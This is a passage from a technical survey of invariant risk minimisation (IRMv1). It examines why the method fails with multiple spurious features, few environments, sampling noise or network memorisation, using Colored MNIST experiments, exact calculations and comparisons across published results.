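Several other experiments add shortcuts to images, but none isolates the number of spurious features as cleanly as the patch does. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined colour with rotation of the digits. They chose settings on validation data that resembled the test environment and obtained these test accuracies:

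| Method | Colour only | Rotation only | Colour and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| V-REx | 30.3% | 62.1% | 23.3% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM, the paper's own method, uses information about how each attribute relates to the label. All 15 existing methods tested, including ERM, fell below 50% on the combined task.

Rotation changes between environments but is independent of the label, so colour remains the only spurious feature in the sense used here. The combined task is harder because the network must also recognise digits at unfamiliar angles. IRM also scored only 50.0% on colour alone, with a standard error of 0.1, which is no better than guessing. The fall to 39.6% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the ratio of spurious features to environments.

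Kaur and colleagues found a similar pattern in bird photographs where the background predicts whether the bird is a land or water species. When they added weather effects unrelated to the species, IRM's accuracy on the worst group of images dropped from 61.2% to 37.7%, and ERM's from 66.0% to 37.0%. A change that does not predict the label can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, and IRM's penalty does not prevent this.

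Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested IRMv1 with many more shortcuts in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. Their Biased MNIST dataset places a digit in a 3 × 3 grid and links seven properties to it, including its colour, its position, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells. Each property takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time in training and 10% at test, which is the chance rate for ten values. IRMv1 scored 38.7%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training.

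This looks like the failure the theory predicts, but the choice of environments makes the result hard to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues grouped images that had the same label and the same values of known shortcuts, and used each group as an environment. IRMv1 normally relies on differences between environments in how strongly a shortcut predicts the label. That strength cannot be measured within a group whose images all share one label. The experiment therefore shows that IRMv1 did not help with this grouping, but not how it would perform with environments like those of Colored MNIST.

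Adding spurious features can even help if they fail independently of one another at test time. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, built MultiColorMNIST, which has ten classes and 32 colour patches, each a separate spurious feature. They averaged networks that had learned different spurious features, and the averages did better on shifted data than the individual networks. They did not test IRMv1 on this dataset.

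Their explanation is that models relying on different spurious features tend to favour different wrong classes. For a picture of a dog with brown fur on grass, a model that uses background might give scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, while one that uses fur might give 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so averaging them gives the correct prediction, dog.

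In the patch experiment, both spurious features reverse at once, so both are wrong on 81% of the test images. Because there are only two classes, they predict the same wrong label on those images. If both features became uninformative instead, with flip rates of 0.5, the rule that IRMv1 learned would score 62.5%, while a rule based on colour alone would score 50%. The second spurious feature prevents IRMv1 from detecting the first, but how much this lowers test accuracy depends on whether the two fail together.

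## Does the limit come from the data, from the invariance principle or from IRMv1's penalty?

IRMv1 can keep a spurious feature for three reasons. The spurious pattern may be the same in every training environment, so that no method could recognise it as spurious from these data. The pattern may be detectable, but only from differences between environments that the ideal IRM constraint does not take into account. Or the ideal constraint may rule the pattern out while IRMv1's penalty, which depends on one number per environment, does not. With binary features and squared loss, one can solve small cases exactly to see which reason applies.

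### Counting equations with binary features

The two-bit model can be extended to one shape bit and k spurious bits. Each bit copies the label and then flips independently. The shape bit flips at the rate of the label noise, α, and each spurious bit flips at a rate that depends on the environment. There are 2^(k+1) possible inputs. The data distribution stays the same if every bit and the label reverse together, so we can limit the search to sign-symmetric predictors, whose output changes sign when all the input bits do. The best predictor is of this kind in every example below. A sign-symmetric predictor has 2^k free values.

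As λ goes to infinity, IRMv1 requires the derivative in its penalty to be zero in every training environment. Call this the scalar constraint. If colour is the only spurious bit, a predictor has two free values. Let a be its output when shape and colour both point to label 1, and b its output when shape points to label 1 and colour to label 0. As with the ten-colour digits, the derivative is a straight line in the flip rate p:

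(1 − p)·A + p·B, where

- A = (1 − α)(a² − a) + α(b² + b) is the average over images with the right colour;
- B = (1 − α)(b² − b) + α(a² + a) is the average over images with the wrong colour.

Two different flip rates therefore require A = B = 0. These are two quadratic equations in two unknowns, so they have at most four isolated solutions.

A patch with flip rate q raises the number of free values to four. The derivative becomes

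(1 − p)(1 − q)·G₁ + (1 − p)q·G₂ + p(1 − q)·G₃ + pq·G₄,

with one average G for each combination of right and wrong cues. Two environments still give only two equations, so the solutions form a two-dimensional family, from which IRMv1 takes the member with the lowest training loss.

This expression is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each flip rate when the others are fixed. For k spurious bits it has 2^k coefficients, so at most 2^k environments can give independent equations. The equation from any further environment is a linear combination of those.

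| Spurious bits k | Free values | Equations from two environments | Most independent equations possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1,024 |

The numbers grow much faster than the k + 1 of the linear Gaussian case because a flexible network can give every combination of cues its own output. The count is a guide to how much freedom remains, not a threshold, since IRMv1 can fail even with every possible independent equation.

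### A failure that more environments do not cure

Kamath and colleagues found such a failure with a single spurious bit, using their task with 10% label noise and training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. The table gives the outputs of each method's solution with unlimited data, and half the mean squared error:

| | ERM | Ideal IRM | Scalar constraint | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when shape and colour point to label 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0 |
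| Output when only shape points to label 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Loss at p = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Loss at p = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Loss at p = 0.9 (reversed) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Kamath and colleagues print 0.28 for ERM's loss in the reversed environment, but the outputs they list give 0.30. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reworks the example and also reports 0.30. With either figure, the scalar constraint does worse than no constraint. As λ rises from zero to infinity, the solution moves smoothly from the ERM column to the scalar one and relies increasingly on colour.

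All three trained predictors have the same sign as the shape bit, so they agree on the label of every image and are right 90% of the time in every environment. The failure is in their confidence, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show it.

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied the exact solutions. Write the predictor as w₁·shape + w₂·colour, and let m = 1 − 2α, the average label when the shape bit is +1. The scalar constraint then allows w₂ = 0 with w₁ equal to 0 or m, which are the zero predictor and the shape rule. It also allows

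w₁ = 1/(2m) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4m²)).

The last two exist only if m² exceeds ½, that is, if the label noise is below 14.6% (or above 85.4%). At the 25% noise of the original Colored MNIST they disappear, and the scalar constraint selects the shape rule. The noise that makes ERM fail therefore also prevents this failure of IRMv1. With logistic loss, the same kind of failure appears when the noise is below about 7.7%.

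Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because two flip rates already force A and B to zero, and all four solutions remain however many environments there are. The choice among them depends only on the average training loss. Kamath and colleagues calculate that the colour-using solution has the lowest loss as long as every training flip rate is below 0.28. The shape rule has the lowest loss only when the average flip rate is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

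IRMv1's penalty alone causes this failure, because ideal IRM finds the shape rule from the same two environments. Jin and colleagues show that V-REx does too. The losses in the two environments are equal only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1.25. No predictor with w₁ = 1.25 has a loss below 0.28, so the shape rule's loss of 0.18 is the lowest among predictors with equal losses.

IRMv1's disadvantage against ERM was less clear in real networks, though it became more visible when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processed the grey digit and the colour separately. IRMv1's objective can be non-convex even in the two-bit model, so ordinary training sometimes stops at a local minimum. Kamath and colleagues avoided this in their exact calculations by listing all the stationary points.

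### Why two environments can be enough for ideal IRM

Kamath and colleagues also prove two positive results. Proposition 5 shows that, in the two-bit model, any two different colour flip rates are enough to identify all the predictors that are feasible at every flip rate, both for ideal IRM and for the scalar constraint. Proposition 8 is much more general, applying whenever the inputs and labels can take only finitely many values and the probability of each combination is an analytic function of parameters that describe the environment. Analytic functions, such as polynomials, are determined everywhere by their values in a small region. Under these conditions, almost any choice of two or more environments gives ideal IRM the same feasible predictors as the whole set of environments would.

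The smoothness condition is essential. In their Proposition 7, a parameter running from 0 to 1 changes only the colour flip rate up to ¼ and only the label noise after that. The probabilities vary continuously, but a learner could not tell, even from infinitely many training environments below ¼, that shape becomes unreliable above it.

Proposition 8 does not contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem that k environments are too few for k Gaussian features, because it involves only finitely many representations. When there are finitely many inputs, a representation amounts to a way of grouping them, and the eight combinations of shape, colour and patch allow 4,140 groupings. Almost every pair of environments exposes any given grouping that relies on a spurious cue. Because the number of groupings is finite, almost every pair exposes all such groupings at once.

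Gaussian features offer infinitely many directions. Any fixed spurious direction fails the invariance test for almost every pair of environments, but every pair has some spurious direction that passes. With two spurious features and equal variances, that direction is at right angles to the difference between the two environments' means, so changing the environments only changes which direction passes. To extend their result to infinite inputs, Kamath and colleagues have to assume training environments that fill a whole region of the parameter space, and they do not know whether a finite number could suffice. They need the same strong assumption for the scalar constraint even when the inputs are finite. For independent binary features, counting equations shows that a finite number is enough, because if the derivative is zero in 2^k suitably different environments, it is also zero for every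 other combination of flip rates.

The exceptions to "almost any" pair also matter in practice, because a pair close to an exception can be hard to tell from one with finite data. The mirrored colour-and-patch design is an exception, as its flip rates of (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1) give the two cues the same combined relation to the label in both environments. If the last rate is changed to 0.11, the average label when both cues point to +1 is 0.946 in one environment and 0.940 in the other. With 25,000 images per environment, the sampling error of that difference is about 0.005, so the difference that ideal IRM needs to detect would barely stand out from the noise.

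### The same count with different environments

A parallel design changes the arrangement of the environments but not their number. It keeps the two environments, the 25% label noise and the two spurious features, colour and patch, but makes both features more reliable in the same environment, with flip rates of (0.1, 0.1) in one and (0.2, 0.2) in the other. When both features point to label 1, their combined log-odds are 4.39 in the first environment and 2.77 in the second. In the mirrored design, they are 3.58 in both.

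This is enough for the full constraint. If a representation groups some images in which both cues point to label 1, without including any in which both point to label 0, the average label in that group is higher in the first environment, which violates the constraint. A representation that satisfies the constraint must therefore merge the two kinds of image. After that, only shape helps predict the label, so ideal IRM selects the shape rule.

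The scalar constraint still leaves a two-dimensional family of predictors. When the shape points to label 1, the predictor with the lowest training loss in this family outputs 0.94 if both cues agree with the shape, 0.27 if the cues disagree with each other, and 0.18 if both contradict the shape. It is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, and these errors cancel within each environment. All three outputs are positive, so the predictor classifies by shape and the cues affect only its confidence.

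The table compares this design with three others. Each entry describes the exact solution with squared loss and unlimited data, tested with both flip rates at 0.9:

| Training flip rates (colour, patch) | Ideal IRM: accuracy | Ideal IRM: loss | Scalar constraint: accuracy | Scalar constraint: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored: (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1) | 14.5% | 1.50 | 14.5% | 1.50 |
| Parallel: (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) | 75% | 0.375 | 75% | 0.66 |
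| Mirrored pair plus (0.1, 0.1) | 75% | 0.375 | 14.5% | 0.82 |
| All four combinations of 0.1 and 0.2 | 75% | 0.375 | 75% | 0.375 |

In the mirrored design, the ideal constraint itself fails. In the parallel design only IRMv1's penalty fails, and it costs confidence but not accuracy.

The third row has three environments for two spurious features, which would satisfy k + 1, and the added environment does let ideal IRM identify the cues as spurious. But IRMv1 has only three equations for four free values, which leaves a one-dimensional family of solutions. The best of these outputs −0.05 when the shape points to label 1 and both cues contradict it. Because this output is negative, the rule follows the cues whenever they agree, as ERM does. The output is so close to zero that a small change in the setting could restore 75% accuracy, though the loss would remain high. IRMv1 needs a fourth environment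 to complete the set of equations, and at 25% label noise the shape rule is then the best remaining solution.

These calculations describe idealised predictors and are not forecasts of a network's score. Colored MNIST experiments usually use cross-entropy, a finite λ and a limited number of training steps.

### What the same environments could reveal

Ideal IRM fails on the mirrored design, even though the data contain evidence against both cues, since each is more reliable in one environment than in the other. A method that treats shape, colour and patch as separate variables would use this evidence. {shape} is the only subset of the three that predicts the label and has a stable relation to it. {colour, patch} fails because, when the two disagree, the label follows colour more often in one environment and the patch more often in the other. IRM does not use this evidence because it allows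 any function of the inputs, including the number of cues that point to label 1.

Research on variable selection that descends from invariant causal prediction confirms that a few environments can be enough when the list of candidates is finite. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) calls a set of variables invariant if the same linear rule gives the expected target in every environment. It shows that one environment never identifies the right set in linear regression, so at least two different environments are necessary. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) states that finitely many environments suffice if every set that includes a variable correlated with the noise in the target has regression coefficients that differ between at least two environments.

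Two environments can also fall short. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) constructs small problems with two features in which two environments leave two invariant sets, and a third environment leaves one. In one of them the third environment shows that both features belong, and in another that only the first does. Gu and colleagues describe a case with a single spurious feature:

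- X₁ has variance ½, and Y is X₁ plus noise with variance ½.
- X₂ is c·Y plus noise with variance 1, where c is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other.

Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives the coefficient c/(c² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. X₂ therefore passes as invariant, although it is an effect of Y and c differs fourfold between the environments. The change does show in the mean squared errors, which are 0.8 and 0.2.

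*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) uses this extra evidence by requiring both the coefficients and the error to stay the same across environments. This rule would exclude X₂ here. However, the stricter test needs a stronger assumption, that the noise in the target has the same distribution in every environment, and Example 1 violates it.

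Some ambiguities come from the data themselves. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four variables, in which X₁ and X₃ cause Y, X₂ influences Y only through X₃, and X₄ is an effect of Y. The three environments disturb only X₁ and X₂. Six sets of variables meet both of their requirements, including {X₁, X₂}, where X₂ replaces X₃, and three sets that contain X₄. No environment disturbs the link from Y to X₄, so the data give no evidence that this link is unreliable. Only X₁ appears in all six sets, so it is the only variable the data identify as a cause.

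Richer environments remove some but not all of this ambiguity. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the target and none of its direct or indirect effects, so the direct causes are the unique smallest invariant set. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) lists similar conditions for its own model, one of which rules out spurious variables that exactly compensate for a missing invariant one.

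IRM can choose the wrong predictor even when all the candidates are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two inputs, each with a perfectly stable relation to the label. A rule based on the first input has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while a rule based on the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes the environment and ranges from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second rule because its training loss is lower, but in other environments that rule's loss can rise almost to 0.50, the loss from always predicting zero. The environments here reveal every invariance and the ideal constraint works as intended, so the failure comes from using training loss to choose among the invariant predictors.

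Networks that learn from pixels have no ready list of variables. Other ways of using the environments still need fewer of them than IRM does, at least in Gaussian models. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, which matches feature distributions across environments, succeeds with high probability using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of k. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) compares class means. Each class supplies its own set of means, so with C classes the method needs k/C + 1 environments, rounded up. Ten classes and ten spurious dimensions would therefore require two environments instead of eleven. In these models, the number of environments IRM needs grows linearly with k because of its constraint, not because the data lack information.

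### The cost of finding an invariant predictor

Gu and colleagues prove that finding an invariant set of variables can be computationally hard even with unlimited data from only two environments. In their problem, an algorithm receives the exact covariances of all the variables in both environments and must decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. The covariances determine the answer, but computing it is NP-hard, which they show by translating 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a question about invariant sets. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer this question in polynomial time for all inputs.

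The problem remains NP-hard (under a randomised version of the translation) when the environments identify the right answer, and also when all the wrong answers differ strongly between environments, so the difficulty does not come from ambiguity. Accepting an approximate answer does not avoid the difficulty either. In ordinary sparse regression, fast methods can predict well even if they choose some wrong variables, but Gu and colleagues show that this cannot be guaranteed here in general.

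Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for invariant directions. They build problems with two environments that exhaustive search can solve from a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard, so their result depends on that assumption. In their synthetic tests, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy.

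Both results concern the worst case, and structure in the data can make the search easier. Zhang and colleagues turn the choice of variables into a mixed-integer program. A solver can then rule out whole groups of candidate sets without checking each one, and can bound how far its current answer is from the best. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm that matches losses across environments, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it assumes a linear causal model and a particular kind of change between environments.

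Computational hardness is unlikely to explain the failure on Colored MNIST with a patch. Once shape, colour and patch are extracted, they have only seven non-empty subsets, few enough to check by hand. The network has to extract these features from pixels, but IRMv1's measured scores in that experiment closely match the exact solution of its objective, so a better optimiser would have found the same rule.

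## Why can adding environments make IRMv1 worse?

IRMv1 needs more environments than spurious features, but someone with a fixed number of labelled images can get more environments only by dividing those images more finely. Bae and colleagues point out this conflict. With a sample budget of N images, k + 1 environments leave at most N/(k + 1) images in each. When the spurious features are independent and two-valued, completing IRMv1's set of equations can take as many as 2^k environments, which leaves fewer still. For the 50,000 training images of Colored MNIST, the shares are:

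| Spurious features k | k + 1 environments | Images in each | 2^k environments | Images in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25,000 | 2 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 16,666 | 4 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 5 | 10,000 | 16 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 7 | 7,142 | 64 | 781 |
| 10 | 11 | 4,545 | 1,024 | 48 |

IRMv1 gets worse with less data, but most of the experiments shrink the total data budget along with the environments, and the total seems to matter more.

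### Two environments with fewer images

Bae and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with the usual two environments, then with half as many images in each. The first two columns give the accuracy in the reversed environment over ten trials. The last two give estimates of how many points more accurate the network is when colour agrees with the label than when it does not. These estimates are calculated from the scores at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9.

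| Method | Accuracy, 25,000 per environment | Accuracy, 12,500 per environment | Colour advantage, 25,000 | Colour advantage, 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 66.9% | 58.5% | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 61.3% | 3.6 | 17.1 |
| meta-IRM | 70.4% | 68.3% | 0.6 | 2.9 |

At a flip rate of 0.1, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.2%, so it had come to rely more on colour and less on shape. If it had only become worse at recognising digits, its accuracy would have fallen at every flip rate. With 6,250 images per environment, IRMv1 and V-REx moved further towards ERM.

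This test halves the total from 50,000 to 25,000 images, so it does not show what splitting alone would do. Two longer series have the same limitation. Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, and Ahuja and colleagues also kept two environments and varied the total. IRMv1's accuracies in the reversed environment were:

| Total training images | Lin and colleagues | Bae and colleagues | Ahuja and colleagues |
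|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | – | – | 67.2% |
| 50,000 | 67.5% | 66.9% | – |
| 30,000 | 63.5% | – | 50.4% |
| 25,000 | – | 58.5% | – |
| 20,000 | 58.7% | – | – |
| 10,000 | 35.6% | – | 39.6% |
| 5,000 | 26.2% | – | 25.1% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 22.9% |

The three groups used different training settings, but all found that IRMv1 loses most of its benefit between 50,000 and 10,000 images. Ahuja and colleagues found that ERM scored between 22% and 30% at every size, and that IRMv1 was no better than ERM at 5,000 images or fewer. They chose λ by performance on held-out training images, but all four candidate values were at least 10,000, so none of them turned the penalty off.

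Digits are also harder to learn from fewer images. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a network trained without the colour cue fell from 72.5% to 67.0% when the total number of images was cut from 50,000 to 10,000. IRMv1's accuracy fell by 32 points over the same range, so poorer digit recognition explains only about a sixth of its drop.

Ahuja and colleagues also built a version of the dataset in which colour depends on whether the label was flipped, rather than on the label. This version was harder for IRMv1, which reached only 55.1% with 60,000 images, compared with 32.4% for ERM. In another version, the relation between the whole image and the label is the same in every environment, so the penalty has nothing to remove. The two methods scored similarly on it at most dataset sizes, with 90.4% for IRMv1 and 91.9% for ERM at 60,000 images.

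Results on real text are similar. Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, studied natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Such datasets contain shortcuts. For example, negation words often signal a contradiction, and sentence pairs that share many words are often labelled as entailment. With about 305,000 training examples, IRMv1 scored 65.1% and ERM 62.6% on examples where the shortcut in the second sentence pointed to the wrong label. ERM did better when data was scarce. For the word-overlap shortcut, IRMv1 did better only at the largest training set size tested.

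That shortcut affected only about half the examples. If the other half contribute nothing to the difference between environments, the difference in IRMv1's derivatives halves and the penalty falls to about a quarter. IRMv1 should therefore need more data when shortcuts are rare, and Dranker and colleagues found that it improved as the shortcuts became more common.

### Splitting the same 50,000 images

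Choe and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of splitting by dividing the same 50,000 Colored MNIST images into 2, 3, 5 or 10 environments, with colour flip rates between 0.1 and 0.3. The rates were evenly spaced except in one variant with five environments.

| Environments | Images in each | IRMv1, training | IRMv1, reversed environment | Variance of the flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
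| 2 | 25,000 | 72.0% | 70.1 ± 0.8% | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 16,667 | 71.8% | 69.6 ± 1.4% | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 72.2% | 68.3 ± 0.8% | 0.0050 |
| 5 (uneven) | 10,000 | 70.9% | 68.5 ± 1.5% | 0.0051 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 72.2% | 68.4 ± 1.4% | 0.0041 |

IRMv1's score fell by less than two points when the number of environments increased from two to ten. ERM scored 28.5% with two environments, so IRMv1 kept almost all of its advantage over ERM.

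The networks in the previous table that trained on 10,000 images in total had 5,000 images per environment, the same as the ten-environment networks, but scored about 30 points less, at 35.6% and 39.6%. The comparison is rough because Choe and colleagues used a wider range of flip rates and a smaller network. Still, a gap this large suggests that the total number of images matters much more than the number in each environment.

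Choe and colleagues attribute the small decline to the narrower gaps between neighbouring environments, and the last column supports this explanation. For a rule that uses only colour, the average squared derivative is proportional to the variance of the flip rates. Placing new environments between two extremes lowers this variance towards a third of its original value. With ten environments, the variance is the same as for two environments with flip rates 0.13 apart instead of 0.2. If this is the only cause, raising λ by a factor of about 2.5 should reverse the decline.

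Their dataset has one spurious feature, and two environments are already enough to deal with it, so the results can show the harm from splitting the data further but not the benefit of extra environments. Repeating the patch experiment with 50,000 images in two, three and four environments would test both.

### How noisy is the penalty?

IRMv1's penalty squares an average derivative, so random error in the average biases the penalty upward. If the derivative for a single image has variance v, the average over n images has variance v/n, and the expected square of that average is the true squared derivative plus v/n.

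For the colour-only rule with outputs ±1.73, each correct prediction contributes −0.26 to the derivative and each wrong one +1.47, which gives a variance of about 0.38. The signal is the true mean squared derivative, 0.0075 for the two original environments. Suppose we split 50,000 images into E environments with flip rates evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.2:

| Environments E | Images in each | Signal | Bias from noise |
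|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.0075 | 0.000015 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.0031 | 0.000076 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.0026 | 0.00076 |
| 330 | about 150 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0025 | 0.0076 |

The bias becomes as large as the signal only at about 330 environments. It is negligible in every experiment described so far, so it cannot explain why IRMv1 fails with two environments of 5,000 images.

The bias also does not favour colour. The variance is about 0.23 for the shape rule, which we want the model to learn, and 0.31 for the ERM rule, which uses both features, so noise adds less to the shape rule's penalty. A model that always outputs zero has no variance, so noise adds nothing to its penalty. With λ at about 91,257 and 25,000 images per environment, noise adds about 0.83 to the shape rule's objective, but the shape rule's loss is only 0.13 lower than the zero model's. By this estimate,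 the zero model should have the lower objective even on the original dataset.

Trained networks usually avoid this for two reasons. First, they have already learned useful outputs when λ jumps, and halving the shape rule's outputs would multiply its penalty several hundred times, which keeps gradient descent from shrinking them. Second, a network can adjust its outputs slightly to cancel the random errors in its training images.

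In tests with reduced training data, Dranker and colleagues found that some IRMv1 runs on natural shortcuts collapsed to near-chance accuracy on both the training and validation data. Researchers can spot and discard these runs without test data. How to adjust λ during training to prevent such collapses is still an open problem.

Ahuja and colleagues remove the bias by grouping the images of each environment into pairs, multiplying the two derivatives in each pair and averaging the products. For a fixed predictor, the expected result equals the true squared derivative. This no longer holds for a network that has trained on the same images, because it may have learned their individual labels.

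### When sampling error breaks the invariance

Noise affects the ideal IRM problem more severely. Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling" because a predictor that is invariant for the true distributions may not be invariant for samples drawn from them.

In the two-bit model, even a small sampling error can rule out the shape rule. If the sampled label noise is 25% in one environment and 25.1% in the other, with balanced labels and colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the average label for a positive shape bit is 0.5 in one environment and 0.498 in the other. The shape rule therefore violates the constraint. Only two of the 15 ways to group the four possible inputs satisfy it. One merges all the inputs, and the other separates those where shape and colour agree from those where they disagree. The average label is zero in every group of both, so the only feasible predictor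 always outputs zero. With 25,000 images per environment, the typical sampling error in the label noise is 0.27 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1-point difference in this example.

IRMv1 tolerates such errors better because its penalty has a finite weight and depends on one number per environment. With two environments, it can also offset a small mismatch by giving colour a little weight. By a first-order estimate, a typical mismatch requires a colour weight of about 0.08, positive or negative, for environments of 25,000 images, and about 0.17 for environments of 5,000. The shape rule's weight is 1.10, so neither colour weight would change the predicted label of a digit that the network recognises clearly.

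Adding environments makes an exact offset harder. A predictor on two bits has four free outputs, and each environment adds an equation they must satisfy, with its own sampling error. With five or more environments, the zero predictor is therefore generally the only exact solution. A small model with a very large λ must then either incur some penalty or output zero, while a large network can satisfy the extra equations by memorising images.

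Bae and colleagues simulated sampling error by giving the two environments different amounts of label noise, with a gap of up to 5 percentage points. As the gap grew, IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment fell, while meta-IRM's stayed about the same. Sampling error typically produces a gap of 1 point when each environment has about 3,750 images and 5 points when each has 150, so the largest gaps tested correspond to very small samples.

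Choe and colleagues had found that IRMv1 instead improved at a gap of 5 points. The direction of the gap may explain the difference. In Bae and colleagues' design, label noise is higher in the environment where colour is more reliable. The shape rule is overconfident there and the colour rule is underconfident, so a rule that mixes them can cancel the two errors. If label noise is instead lower in that environment, cancelling the errors requires a negative weight on colour, which raises accuracy once colour reverses.

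Noise can also badly hurt IRMv1 in small models. Lin and colleagues fitted linear models to a regression problem like Example 1, with two invariant and two spurious inputs. IRMv1's mean squared error on shifted data rose from 2.15 with 5,000 training examples to 13.75 with 500. ERM's error stayed between 27 and 30, and a model trained without the spurious inputs had an error of about 1. A model with four coefficients cannot memorise 500 noisy targets, so the increase in IRMv1's error must come from sampling error or difficulties in training. In similar regressions with ten inputs, Ahuja and colleagues found that IRMv1's coefficients were closer to the invariant ones than ERM's were, with as few as 50 examples.

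### How overfitting hides a spurious feature

Large networks can memorise their training labels, which makes the invariance penalty uninformative. Lin and colleagues prove that any model with zero loss on every training example solves both the ideal IRM problem and IRMv1, whichever features it uses. A loss cannot go below zero, so no other classifier does better in any environment. The loss is at its minimum, so the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is zero.

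With cross-entropy, a network can approach zero loss but never reach it, though the penalty shrinks quickly as the loss falls. If the network assigns a probability of 99% to each training example's label, its squared derivative is 0.0021. At 99.9%, the squared derivative is 0.00005, far below the 0.0033 of the ERM rule that learns no individual labels.

Memorising a small share of the training images can be enough to bring the IRMv1 penalty to zero. Take a colour rule with outputs ±2.20, which is the right confidence for the environment where colour is right 90% of the time. In the other environment, colour is right 80% of the time, so the rule is overconfident and the derivative is 2.20 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.22. If the network also memorises half of the images in that environment whose colour is wrong, its training accuracy there rises to 90% and the derivative drops to zero. The memorised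 labels don't help on new images, and in the reversed environment the network is right only 10% of the time.

The network has to memorise 2,500 images when each environment has 25,000, but only 500 when each has 5,000. If we keep the total at 50,000 and split it into more environments, with flip rates evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.2, it still has to memorise 2,500. This kind of overfitting depends on the total number of images and the size of the network, and hardly at all on how many environments share the images. This matches the difference between Choe and colleagues' results and those of the groups that reduced the total.

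Training accuracy supports the same explanation. With 10,000 images in total, Lin and colleagues' IRMv1 network reached 86.4% on the training data, more than any rule based on shape and colour can achieve on average. In Choe and colleagues' experiment, training accuracy stayed at about 72% as the number of environments rose from two to ten, so splitting the data further did not noticeably increase memorisation.

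Lin and colleagues also trained networks with ERM. Throughout training, they measured the invariance penalty without applying it and counted how many test predictions changed when they altered the colour. Both rose as the networks learned colour. Later the penalty fell to zero as the networks memorised the training data, but 60% to 70% of predictions still depended on colour. The penalty reached zero sooner in wider networks and with fewer images.

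The penalty reduced the reliance on colour but did not remove it. With 10,000 or 20,000 images, the penalties of IRMv1 and similar methods fell to zero while 20% to 40% of predictions still changed with colour. Bae and colleagues found IRMv1's penalty close to zero with 25,000, 12,500 and 6,250 images per environment, although accuracy in the reversed environment differed greatly. A low training penalty is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using colour.

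The obvious response is to make memorisation harder. Lin and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every label. With 10,000 images, the results for IRMv1 were:

| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.001 | no | 86.4% | 35.6% |
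| 0.001 | yes | 84.2% | 41.9% |
| 0.01 | no | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.01 | yes | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| 0.1 | no | 50.5% | 50.4% |

Test accuracy is higher when the network memorises less, but the best accuracy is about the same as guessing. The strongest weight decay keeps the network from learning anything.

### Bayesian IRM

Lin and colleagues' remedy is Bayesian IRM, which replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. The distribution gives more weight to classifiers that explain the data well, and it stays broad when data is scarce. Training repeats three steps:

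1. Turn the images into features with a neural network, and estimate a distribution over classifiers from the features of all environments together.
2. Estimate a separate distribution for each environment.
3. Update the feature network to fit the labels, with a penalty for how much better each environment's own distribution predicts its labels than the shared one does.

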